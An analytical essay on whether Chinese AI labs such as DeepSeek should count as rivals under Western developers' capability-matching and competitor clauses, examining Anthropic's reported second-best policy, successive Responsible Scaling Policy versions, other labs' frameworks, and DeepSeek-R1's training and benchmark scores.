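# Whether Chinese AI labs count as rivals when a Western lab limits itself to matching others' models

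## What a restraint rule is and why the list of rivals matters

A restraint rule is a developer's promise to limit what it trains or releases based on what other developers have done. The best-known version is a promise to match, under which the developer may release a model about as capable as the best model a rival has already released, but no more capable. In a looser version, the developer promises to hold back only while it leads. Neither version can be applied until someone decides which developers count as rivals, a group called the rival set. A threshold policy needs no such list, because the developer names a level of capability in advance and promises not to pass it without particular safeguards (filters, monitoring, protection against theft), whatever anybody else does.

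The release of DeepSeek-R1 shows why the list of rivals matters. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek published the model's weights, or parameters, so anyone could run or modify R1 and DeepSeek could not recall it. The company reported results close to those of o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had released the month before. Suppose a Western lab has promised only to match its rivals' models, and has a finished but unreleased model about as capable as R1. If DeepSeek counts as a rival and R1 was as good as DeepSeek reported, the lab may release its model now. If DeepSeek doesn't count, the lab has to wait unless another rival is at that level.

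The same question arises for at least four Chinese developers besides DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up also founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, founded in 2019 by researchers from Tsinghua University and known abroad as Z.ai, makes the GLM series. Xiaomi, better known for phones and electric cars, joined them in 2025 with its MiMo models. All five have published open weights for at least some of their models.

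### Where the idea came from

The idea of matching goes back to the summer of 2022, when Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, finished training the first Claude and chose not to release it. *Inside Anthropic* (2024), Perrigo's profile for TIME, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if they both betray than if they both cooperate. In 2024 he suspected that he had made the right choice, but he did not think it was clear-cut.

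Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) explains that the company generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It adds that Anthropic held Claude back for safety research and began to deploy it once the gap to the public state of the art was smaller. The essay also argues against falling far behind, because some safety problems might appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. A cautious lab that never worked with such models would therefore slow the research it existed to do. Anyone who accepts both arguments will want a lab to stay close to the frontier without advancing it, and matching other labs' models is the obvious way to do that.

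But the essay doesn't promise to match other labs' models. The sentence about the gap describes a past decision, and the sentence about the rate of progress describes a wish. Anthropic's announced commitments for the near future were threshold commitments, under which it would develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether the 2023 release had matched other labs' models. A commenter on the forum copy of the essay took "smaller" to mean that Claude was still somewhat ahead of any public model, but said they were unsure.

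### What people heard Anthropic promise

The stronger version of the stance comes from reported conversations, some more direct than others. In 2023, the same commenter recalled an unnamed Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the actual front. This is hearsay, and the commenter said only that the employee's words were "something like" this.

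The fullest account comes from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who talked with Amodei in late October 2022. He described the conversation after Claude 3 launched in March 2024, in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* (2024). He came away believing that Anthropic would invest heavily in scale and build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, but would "only release access to second-best models" and would wait for someone else to release something better before catching up. He added that the first two generations of Claude had fitted this policy, since Claude 2 was still well short of GPT-4. His account is first-hand and detailed, but it is one person's recollection of an impression from about seventeen months earlier.

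Amodei reportedly gave Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and an early Anthropic investor, the impression of a firmer commitment, "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". This account comes from *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author thought the same attitude was common at Anthropic around 2022, "although not a hard public commitment".

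Gwern's version of the rule, under which a lab releases only second-best models, bars the lab from ever holding first place. Moskovitz's version rules out only *meaningful* advances, so the lab may lead by a small margin, and somebody has to decide how small. It is unclear from Amodei's public remarks which he meant. In podcast interviews he said that Anthropic should not race ahead or build models far bigger than other organisations' models, and that it should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. A critic who cited those interviews in the *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* thread conceded that Amodei had not ruled out pushing the frontier in any of them, but thought he had strongly suggested that Anthropic wouldn't.

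### The dispute over Claude 3

The issue became pressing with Claude 3 because of how Anthropic advertised it. The launch announcement described Opus, the largest of the three models, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Anthropic also wrote in *Model Card Claude 3* (2024) that Opus "sets a new standard on measures of reasoning, math, and coding". To people who believed in the second-best policy, these claims read like an announcement that the policy was over.

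Whether the model really led was less clear. *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* pointed out that most of the published comparisons were with the original GPT-4 of a year earlier. A newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, beat Opus on every benchmark for which both had scores, as Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote. Opus probably still led on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but nobody had yet tested GPT-4 Turbo on it. Perrigo, writing some months later, called Claude 3 the most capable public system "by some measures". Anthropic therefore had a fair defence under Moskovitz's version of the rule, but whether it had broken Gwern's version depended on which GPT-4 and which benchmark one picked. One critic found the launch misleading either way, because Anthropic had either overstated the model or done what it had led people to think it would not do.

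Anthropic employees answered that there had been no commitment to break. One wrote in the same thread that, before joining, they had understood the strategy more loosely, as thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. The argument continued under another LessWrong post, *Anthropic AI made the right call* (2024), where an employee with long-standing ties to the company's senior staff reported having basically never heard of the supposed promise before the Claude 3 launch. The employee said that what people had heard in 2022 were "not commitments, just general thoughts about strategy", which came to sound like a promise as people repeated them. An opponent replied that a different member of staff had confidently called the belief widespread in 2022, and sent the quotation privately. The employee read it and disputed the opponent's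 description of it. Another participant found the whole story implausible, since no company with hundreds of staff and billions in investment would keep such a promise for long.

Critics in the *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* thread also quoted a leaked investor pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the firms with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". They thought this contradicted the assurances to Moskovitz. Gwern disagreed and argued that a company can be far ahead in what it has trained and still sell the public only its second-best model. His reply points to a gap in the reported rule, which limits releases but not training. A lab could follow the rule exactly and still get further ahead of its rivals with models it hasn't released.

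It is hard to get from this record to a broken promise. Two people with little reason to coordinate, an essayist and an investor, reportedly took away from Amodei something close to a matching rule, and that is good evidence that he described one. No participant produced a text. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signals" for statements or actions that cost the sender something if the sender backs down, and counts public commitments before an audience among them. An impression left in a private conversation costs very little to abandon, and the author of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* complained after the launch that Anthropic still had not clarified what it considered binding. (Whether the launch did any harm is a separate argument. The author of *Was releasing Claude-3 net-negative?* (2024) thought it unlikely to make OpenAI release its next model any sooner,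 which would hold whether or not Anthropic had promised anything.)

None of these accounts lists the rivals. According to Gwern, Anthropic would wait for "someone else" to go first. DeepSeek did not yet exist when he and Amodei spoke.

### The ceiling

A small amount of notation shows when the list makes a difference. Let $c_j$ be the score of the most capable model that lab $j$ has released so far, and let $R_i$ be the rival set that lab $i$ uses. Lab $i$'s ceiling is the highest capability that any member of the set other than $i$ has released:

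$$\text{ceiling}_i = \max_{j \in R_i,\ j \neq i} c_j$$

Lab $i$ follows a matching rule if its new model scores no higher than this limit. The condition $j \neq i$ excludes the lab's own earlier releases, so exceeding the limit once does not by itself raise the limit for the lab's later models.

Now add a group $K$ of Chinese labs to the set. The new ceiling is the larger of two numbers, the old ceiling and the best score in $K$. It rises only if the best Chinese model beats the best model of every other rival. Take three Western labs whose best released models score 90, 84 and 80 on some invented test, and add one Chinese lab at various levels:

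| Rival set | Ceiling for Lab A (own best 90) | Ceiling for Lab B (own best 84) | Ceiling for Lab C (own best 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western labs only | 84 | 90 | 90 |
| With a Chinese lab at 82 | 84 | 90 | 90 |
| With a Chinese lab at 87 | 87 | 90 | 90 |
| With a Chinese lab at 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

A Chinese lab at 82 changes no one's ceiling. At 87, it raises only the ceiling of the leader, Lab A, because Labs B and C could already match A's 90, while A can't count its own model as a rival's. A Chinese lab raises everyone's ceiling only if it leads the whole field.

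Real scores from March 2024 look like the second row. A commenter in the *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* thread ran several models on 267 Connections puzzles, a word-grouping game from the *New York Times*. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0, Claude 3 Opus 27.3, the best model from the French company Mistral 17.7, and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 10.7. On that test, Anthropic's ceiling was 31.0 and OpenAI's was 27.3, whether or not Alibaba counted as a rival. One hobbyist's puzzle set is weak evidence about general capability, but how far Qwen trailed helps explain why people could argue for weeks about whether Anthropic had passed its rivals while considering only American ones.

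By January 2025 the third row had become conceivable. If Anthropic or Google counted OpenAI as a rival, o1 had already set the ceiling at about the level DeepSeek claimed for R1. Either lab could have released a model that strong without citing DeepSeek, so the decision about R1 is easy for them. OpenAI could not count o1 because it was OpenAI's own model. If OpenAI had been under a matching rule, its ceiling would have depended on the best model that Anthropic, Google and the rest had released, and R1 might have raised it.

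The leader gains little from a higher ceiling. In the table, Lab A already has a model at 90 on the market. A ceiling of 87 instead of 84 lets it add a new model at 86, perhaps a cheaper one, which few people drafting a rule would have wanted to forbid. The Chinese lab matters more under the looser promise, to hold back only while leading. Suppose A's lead is its own best score minus its ceiling, and A has promised to hold back whenever that lead is 5 points or more. Against Western rivals its lead is 6, so it must hold back. Adding the Chinese lab at 87 shrinks the lead to 3, which ends the restraint and frees A to release a model at 95, even though the Chinese lab is still behind.

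Capability also covers more than one skill. If a rule sets a separate ceiling for each skill, a Chinese lab needs to lead in only one to affect the limits. Suppose the best Western scores in mathematics are 85 and 80, and a Chinese lab scores 88. Counting that lab as a rival raises every Western lab's mathematics ceiling to 88, even if the Chinese lab is far behind at coding. Separate ceilings also allow a lab to match one rival's coding and another's mathematics in a single model, producing a better model than any yet released without exceeding any ceiling.

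### Two kinds of rival

So far, "rival" has meant a lab whose capability sets a ceiling. People also cite rivals to excuse weaker safeguards. They argue that if a competitor already offers a comparable model with few protections, strict protections on one's own model prevent little harm and only lose customers. We can call a lab cited in this way a safeguards rival, and a lab that sets a ceiling a capability rival.

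Being a rival in capability is easy to confuse with being a rival in safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central pledge of its threshold policy, which had tied further development to adequate safeguards. The Issuepedia wiki page *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told TIME that unilateral commitments had stopped making sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan denied that the company was capitulating to the market. Competitors that are blazing ahead are rivals in capability, but the pledge concerned safeguards. A competitor's speed does not by itself show that its models lack protections, or that weaker protections elsewhere would do no harm.

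A ceiling depends on the most capable lab in the set, but an excuse for weak safeguards depends on the least careful lab with a model at the relevant level, even if other labs have more capable models. The Chinese lab at 82 in the table does not change any ceiling. But if it publishes open weights without effective filters, a Western lab could cite it as a reason to drop filters from its own models at 82 and below. Chinese developers are therefore likely to matter as safeguards rivals earlier, and to more Western labs, than as capability rivals.

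Adding a rival to the list can raise the ceiling on capability or lower the standard of care, but it can never tighten the rule, so a company with a finished model to sell has a reason to prefer a long list. A drafter can limit the damage by keeping two lists, one for capability and one for safeguards. A Western lab could then treat DeepSeek's R1 as permission to release an equally capable model and still keep every filter it would have used if DeepSeek had released nothing.

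## Reading existing policies for who counts as a competitor

If a company has defined which developers count as rivals, the definition should be in its safety policy. Several of these policies contain clauses about what other developers do, usually to explain when the company may relax its own precautions. When reading such a clause, it helps to ask whom it names, what triggers it (a rival's capability, a rival's lack of safeguards, or both), what the company may do once it applies, and who decides that it applies. The answers can be in different parts of the document, with the trigger in a footnote and the decision-maker in a chapter on governance, so a clause quoted on its own may answer only two of the four questions.

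Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the threshold policy whose central pledge the company dropped in February 2026, is the best document to practise on. It was the first framework of its kind, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. (Their post, on the blog of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives their own views.) Anthropic has also replaced the policy's clause on competitors twice and keeps the old versions online (Anthropic, 2026), so anyone can trace how it changed who counts as a competitor.

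### The emergency exception of 2023

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels, sets of security and deployment measures that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its models got ahead of the measures for their level. The passage on how Anthropic updates the policy includes one exception concerning other developers. In an "extreme emergency", Anthropic "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions".

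Anthropic's exception covers "a clearly bad actor", with "a rogue state" as the example. It applies only if the actor is scaling up its AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is likely and imminent unless someone stops it, and if AI would be useful in stopping it. The policy states no limit on how far Anthropic may then loosen its rules. Anthropic decides, but only in consultation with governmental authorities, and it promised to make its case in public as far as possible. Updates to the policy also needed the board's approval, after consultation with an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so presumably both would have had a say.

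Anthropic's clauses on competitors don't identify rivals by country. The closest wording is "rogue state", which appears only as an example of a bad actor and usually refers to governments such as North Korea's. Whatever one thinks of the Chinese government, R1 would not have met the test of putting the world in imminent danger, because it was only about as good as a model OpenAI was already selling.

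A footnote elsewhere in version 1.0 is more relevant to Chinese labs. Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could do without it, so a model might later drop to a lower safety level if dangerous information became easier to find. But Anthropic left other companies' language models out of this baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". If other models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Outside the emergency, then, no other developer, Chinese or otherwise, could count as a rival whose models justified weaker safeguards.

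### The broader clause of 2024

Anthropic reversed that position thirteen months later. A footnote in version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 15 October 2024, deals with "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" that passes one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards. If that actor poses a serious risk to the world, Anthropic reasoned, its own addition to the risk would be small, and it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". (This is the argument from marginal risk, which a later section weighs.)

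In the footnote, "actor" could cover a government programme as well as a company, and "ecosystem" is not limited to any country. The footnote names only the United States. If Anthropic lowers its safeguards, it must acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. That remedy fits an American rival better than a Chinese one, because American regulators can give orders to OpenAI but can influence a lab in Hangzhou only indirectly, for instance by restricting the chips it can buy.

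The trigger depends on both a model's safeguards and whether its capabilities pass fixed thresholds. One threshold in version 2.0 was the ability to help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, beyond what they could have done with the online resources of 2023. The other was the ability either to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or to speed up AI progress dramatically. A rival could trail Anthropic by a year and still trigger the clause if its model had passed a threshold and lacked safeguards. So the clause concerns safeguards rivals, which could include the trailing Chinese lab from the last section's example, at 82 on the invented test.

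The decision was up to Anthropic. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, would propose the change, and the board would approve it in consultation with the Trust. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to consult governments before loosening anything, but the 2024 footnote required it only to lobby one government if it did.

This version was in force when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so it is the one to apply. DeepSeek had published the weights, so it could not make people who downloaded them keep its filters, and could not provide "equivalent" safeguards. But R1 also had to pass a threshold. At the time, Anthropic ran all its own models under ASL-2, the ordinary level of precaution, and it did not activate the stricter ASL-3 measures until May 2025. If R1 was no more dangerous than those models, it had not passed a threshold,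 and Anthropic had no stricter safeguards in place to lower. Only evidence that R1 gave real help with weapons would change this conclusion. Anthropic could have looked for that evidence by downloading and testing the model.

Anthropic carried the footnote unchanged into version 2.2 in May 2025, and it stayed in force until February 2026. It was easy to miss, since the changelog for version 2.0 lists eleven notable changes but not the footnote. Williams and Freund point out that the footnote made all of the company's commitments "conditional in principle". They add that Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding, and did not correct people who took it that way. The matching promise that people heard in 2022 had caused the same kind of trouble, but this time the policy was in writing, and anyone who read the footnotes could have known about the condition.

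### Appendix A of version 3

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February 2026, has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", which sets out three scenarios and what Anthropic will do in each. The wording of the scenarios is the same in version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, though Anthropic has changed the text around them.

Two of the three scenarios depend on the term "highly capable". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) treats a model as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. That happens if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. "Dramatically" means twice the pace that Anthropic would otherwise expect,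 and twice the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to the work. If effective computing power usually grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means two ninefold gains in one year, or about 81-fold growth. Under version 3.4, a steady pace doesn't qualify, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

This is a very high bar, and R1 was nowhere near it. The test is also awkward to apply to other companies because Anthropic wrote it about its own models and staff. An outsider can't easily tell whether a model in Beijing could replace the researchers of a company in San Francisco. Both scenarios require Anthropic to make that judgement about competitors' models that do not exist yet.

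The "Anthropic in the lead" scenario applies if Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment as needed to get one. The duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

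Because the wording is "no other competitor", a single Chinese lab that is about to build a highly capable model is enough to take Anthropic out of the lead and remove this duty to delay, even if every American rival is two years behind. The word is "develop", not "release", so a model that nobody outside the Chinese lab has used still counts. The policy doesn't specify how soon "soon" is or how large a "significant" lead is. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that its rivals are far behind before the duty begins, which is hard to get when a lab keeps its training runs secret. Ending the duty takes less, since Anthropic need only stop believing that its lead is significant.

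**"Competitors have strong safety measures."** This scenario applies if Anthropic has strong evidence about the precautions of "all competitors" that have a highly capable model or are close to having one. Each of them must be able to argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay its own models until it does.

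The important word is "all". Suppose an American lab and a Chinese lab are both about to build highly capable models. The American lab has a convincing case that its model is safe, and the Chinese lab has none. Anthropic then has no duty under this scenario to equal the safeguards of either, including those of the careful American lab, which has changed nothing. A Chinese lab that took excellent precautions but published no account of them could have the same effect, because Anthropic would lack strong evidence. (The lab need only be "able to make" a strong argument, so it doesn't have to publish one, but Anthropic still has to find out somehow.)

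The two scenarios together give these results:

| Who else is close to a highly capable model | Must Anthropic delay because it leads? | Must it equal rivals' safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, on clear evidence | Yes, until it has a strong safety argument | No rivals to equal |
| An American lab with a strong safety argument | No | Yes |
| That lab, and a Chinese lab with a strong safety argument | No | Yes |
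| That lab, and a Chinese lab without one | No | No |
| Perhaps a secretive Chinese lab, with little evidence about its progress or its safeguards | No | No |

The conditions in the table don't depend on whether the other lab is Chinese. The same duties would lapse if a careless American lab were in the same position. Chinese labs are a special case only if they are more likely than others to be close to such a model, or less likely to show what precautions they take.

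Under the **"general upleveling"** scenario, Anthropic must make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and would cost it no more to put in place. It need not delay anything in the meantime. "A competitor" means any competitor, even one without a very good model. If Zhipu invented a cheap filter that worked better than Anthropic's, Anthropic would have to try to match it. A longer list of rivals can therefore add to a lab's duties under this scenario, whereas it could only loosen them under the rules described in the last section.

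### Who a "competitor" is, and who decides

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy doesn't define "competitor". It also refers to "relevant competitors" and "other relevant AI developers" without defining "relevant". It never mentions a rival's country, and it describes states as dangers only when they back people who might steal or misuse a model. Even then, Anthropic distinguishes threats by conduct. Its security recommendations concern attackers outside a credible safety regime, and developers inside one need not treat each other as threats to their models' weights. That exemption would cover a Chinese lab under such a regime but not an American lab outside it.

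The natural reading of Anthropic's policy is that Chinese labs count as competitors. Anthropic explains in the introduction that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This could happen wherever those developers are, so leaving out Chinese labs would defeat the purpose of the appendix. A reader could argue for a narrower reading, because in ordinary business English a competitor sells to the same customers, and a lab that gives away its weights arguably isn't selling anything. The introduction makes that reading hard to defend, but Anthropic could still adopt it without violating the wording of its policy, and could switch between the two readings from one release to the next.

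Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation" and decides on development and release together with the chief executive, with no government role in the decision. According to Appendix A, Anthropic will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, an assessment that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Outside reviewers have to see a report only if it both covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, or if the Trust asks for a review.

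The Risk Report is the most useful document for someone checking compliance. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and defends going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors. In practice, the labs in that comparison serve as the list of competitors that Appendix A leaves out. But Anthropic has to include the comparison only when those conditions hold, and it may redact parts of what it publishes.

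When neither of the first two scenarios applies, Anthropic is still bound by its promise to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, whatever other companies do. Under the 2024 footnote, another actor's unprotected model could have justified lowering those protections, but under version 3 it can't unless Anthropic changes the policy again. Anthropic also remains free to pause. In April 2026, after readers had asked about the wording, it added to version 3.1 that the commitments on competitors do not rule out caution in other cases, which it described as clarifying something already true. In version 3.4, the sentence reads that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even outside the three scenarios. Because this only describes an attitude, nobody could show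 that Anthropic had broken it.

### The defence of version 3

Anthropic (2026), the announcement of version 3, mentions neither DeepSeek nor any other Chinese lab and gives other reasons for weakening the company's policy. One is that the old thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Claude models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high either. Even a long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and by the time such trials finish, stronger models are available. Anthropic also blames slow government action and a political climate that favours competitiveness over safety. It warns that a single company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, citing the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

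In the policy itself, Anthropic worries that if one developer pauses and others go on without strong protections, the careful developer will lose its place in research and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", and that sentence was still in the policy in July 2026, a year and a half after DeepSeek released R1. By Anthropic's account, then, no lab in China or anywhere else had yet put it in the position the appendix is meant for.

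Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defended it in a blog post. Williams and Freund quote him as accepting that the retreat from implied promises to pause is "the biggest change of RSP v3". He argued that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely", that the ASL-3 protections had taken a great deal of effort, and that the highest security standards are out of reach for now. Anthropic also argues that the old policy gave a company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would require expensive safeguards or a pause.

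Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, and ended with a more favourable one. They think Anthropic could have paused, used the promise's escape clause, or dropped the promise openly and explained why. Pausing would have meant falling behind, and using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer dropping the promise openly, and they value the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have alarmed the public more than a report that finds the risk too high while defending the release. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing such reports. If the problem is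 collective action, they argue, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

Their most useful observation for the question of Chinese labs is that the old policy began with strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if competitors were careless, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards and has Anthropic raise them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. This changes what happens when nobody knows much about a lab. Before 2026, Anthropic had to conclude that some other actor posed a serious risk before it could lower its safeguards, so ignorance about a Chinese lab left them unchanged. Now it needs clear or strong evidence about its competitors before the extra duties begin, so they don't apply when too little is known about a Chinese lab.

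The defence is persuasive on its main point, that a promise a company would drop under pressure is worth little and leaves people who rely on it worse off than if it had never been made. But that is no reason to leave "competitor" undefined. A sentence naming the labs that count, or the test for adding one, would place almost no burden on Anthropic and would not commit it to a pause it couldn't sustain. Williams and Freund similarly criticise the absence of other easy promises, such as requiring board approval before the company releases any model above a set capability.

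### Clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a clause much like Anthropic's 2024 footnote. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that the danger has changed, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are tighter than Anthropic's were in 2024, but the last is easy to meet when the other developer has published open weights, since almost any filter is more protective than none.

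The February 2025 frameworks from Google DeepMind and Meta are looser on this point. Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant organisation adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others do. Meta built the comparison into its definition of danger by asking whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophic outcome. If someone else's model already enables it, Meta's may not count as dangerous, even without a special clause about other developers. None of these passages distinguishes other developers by country, so a Chinese lab could trigger any of them. Companies revise these documents often, so anyone judging a release should check the version in force at the time.

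### How far these clauses are from matching

None of these policies limits how capable a model can be, as a matching rule would. The 2023 and 2024 clauses, like OpenAI's, concern how much protection a company must provide, and a company that provides all of it may release a model far better than anyone else's. If a Western lab had finished a model as good as R1, nothing in these policies would have made its release depend on what DeepSeek had done.

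The lead scenario in Appendix A comes closest to a matching rule, because it resembles the looser promise to hold back only while leading. But a leader under that promise has to wait for its rivals, whereas Anthropic as leader has to wait only until it has a strong safety argument, after which it may extend its lead as far as it likes. The scenario also covers only models that could take over AI research, and it counts rivals' unreleased work, which a matching rule ignores. Someone drafting a matching rule can borrow the delay and the board approval from these documents, but will have to write their own ceiling and list of rivals.

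## Testing whether DeepSeek-R1 had reached the frontier

A list of rivals is no use until somebody knows how good each rival's models are. On the day of a release, the developer's own figures are often the only ones around, and a company hoping for a higher ceiling has no reason to doubt them. A procedure agreed in advance makes it harder to take such figures on trust:

1. Fix the date. For R1 it is 20 January 2025, and whatever other labs released afterwards doesn't count.
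2. Fix the comparison model, down to the version. In this section, "frontier" means the best models that anyone had released by that date, unless the text says that it includes unreleased ones.
3. Choose the tests before looking at the scores, and include some skills that the developer did not train for.
4. Look for results that the developer did not produce, or run the tests yourself.
5. State the lag separately for each skill, and name the two events it runs between.

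The third step requires some knowledge of how the developer trained the model, because training on one kind of problem can raise some scores a lot and barely change others.

### How DeepSeek built and released R1

R1 started as V3-Base, a general language model that DeepSeek had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from Chinese and English web pages and e-books. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. To teach V3-Base to reason, the company used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes using problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with one final answer and programming problems with test cases. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, a correct answer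 earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The model also earned a reward for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

For each problem the model wrote a group of $G$ answers, and the training compared each answer with the rest of its group. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, the comparison gives it the value

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

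Suppose the model writes 16 answers and gets 4 right. Leaving the format reward aside, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a normalized score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same score and the problem adds nothing to the training. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

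DeepSeek first applied this training to V3-Base with no worked solutions to imitate, and called the result R1-Zero. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. (The R1-Zero figure is 77.9% in the revised paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025.) But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base, trained it on a few thousand readable examples, and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then added training material on writing and factual questions, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. These extra stages mainly made the model more pleasant to use. In the revised paper, R1 scores 92.3 on ArenaHard, a test of general requests, compared with 53.6 for R1-Zero, but its AIME score is less than two points higher.

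The reasoning stage was cheap. Guo and colleagues put it at 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. In *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, Epoch AI estimated that the main training run of V3 cost about $5.3 million at the same hourly price. Neither figure includes failed experiments, salaries or the purchase of the chips.

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, and charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens to run it on DeepSeek's own servers. OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1-preview, the early version of o1, at $15 and $60, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*. The open weights matter more than the price for judging R1's capability, because any laboratory with enough chips could download the model and test it the week it was released. OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek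 had copied from its models, which the next section discusses, makes no difference to how well R1 performed.

### The scores DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek compared R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1 and with several other models. The table lists the ten tests that have scores for both R1 and o1 in the revised paper. It also includes the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's flagship at the time but was not a reasoning model.

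| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 | 16.0 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems of mixed difficulty | 97.3 | 96.4 | 78.3 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Competitive programming | 2,029 | 2,061 | 717 |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 | 38.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 49.2 | 48.9 | 50.8 |
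| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 | 45.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 71.5 | 75.7 | 65.0 |
| MMLU | General knowledge, multiple choice | 90.8 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 92.2 | 90.2 | 88.3 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 | 28.4 |

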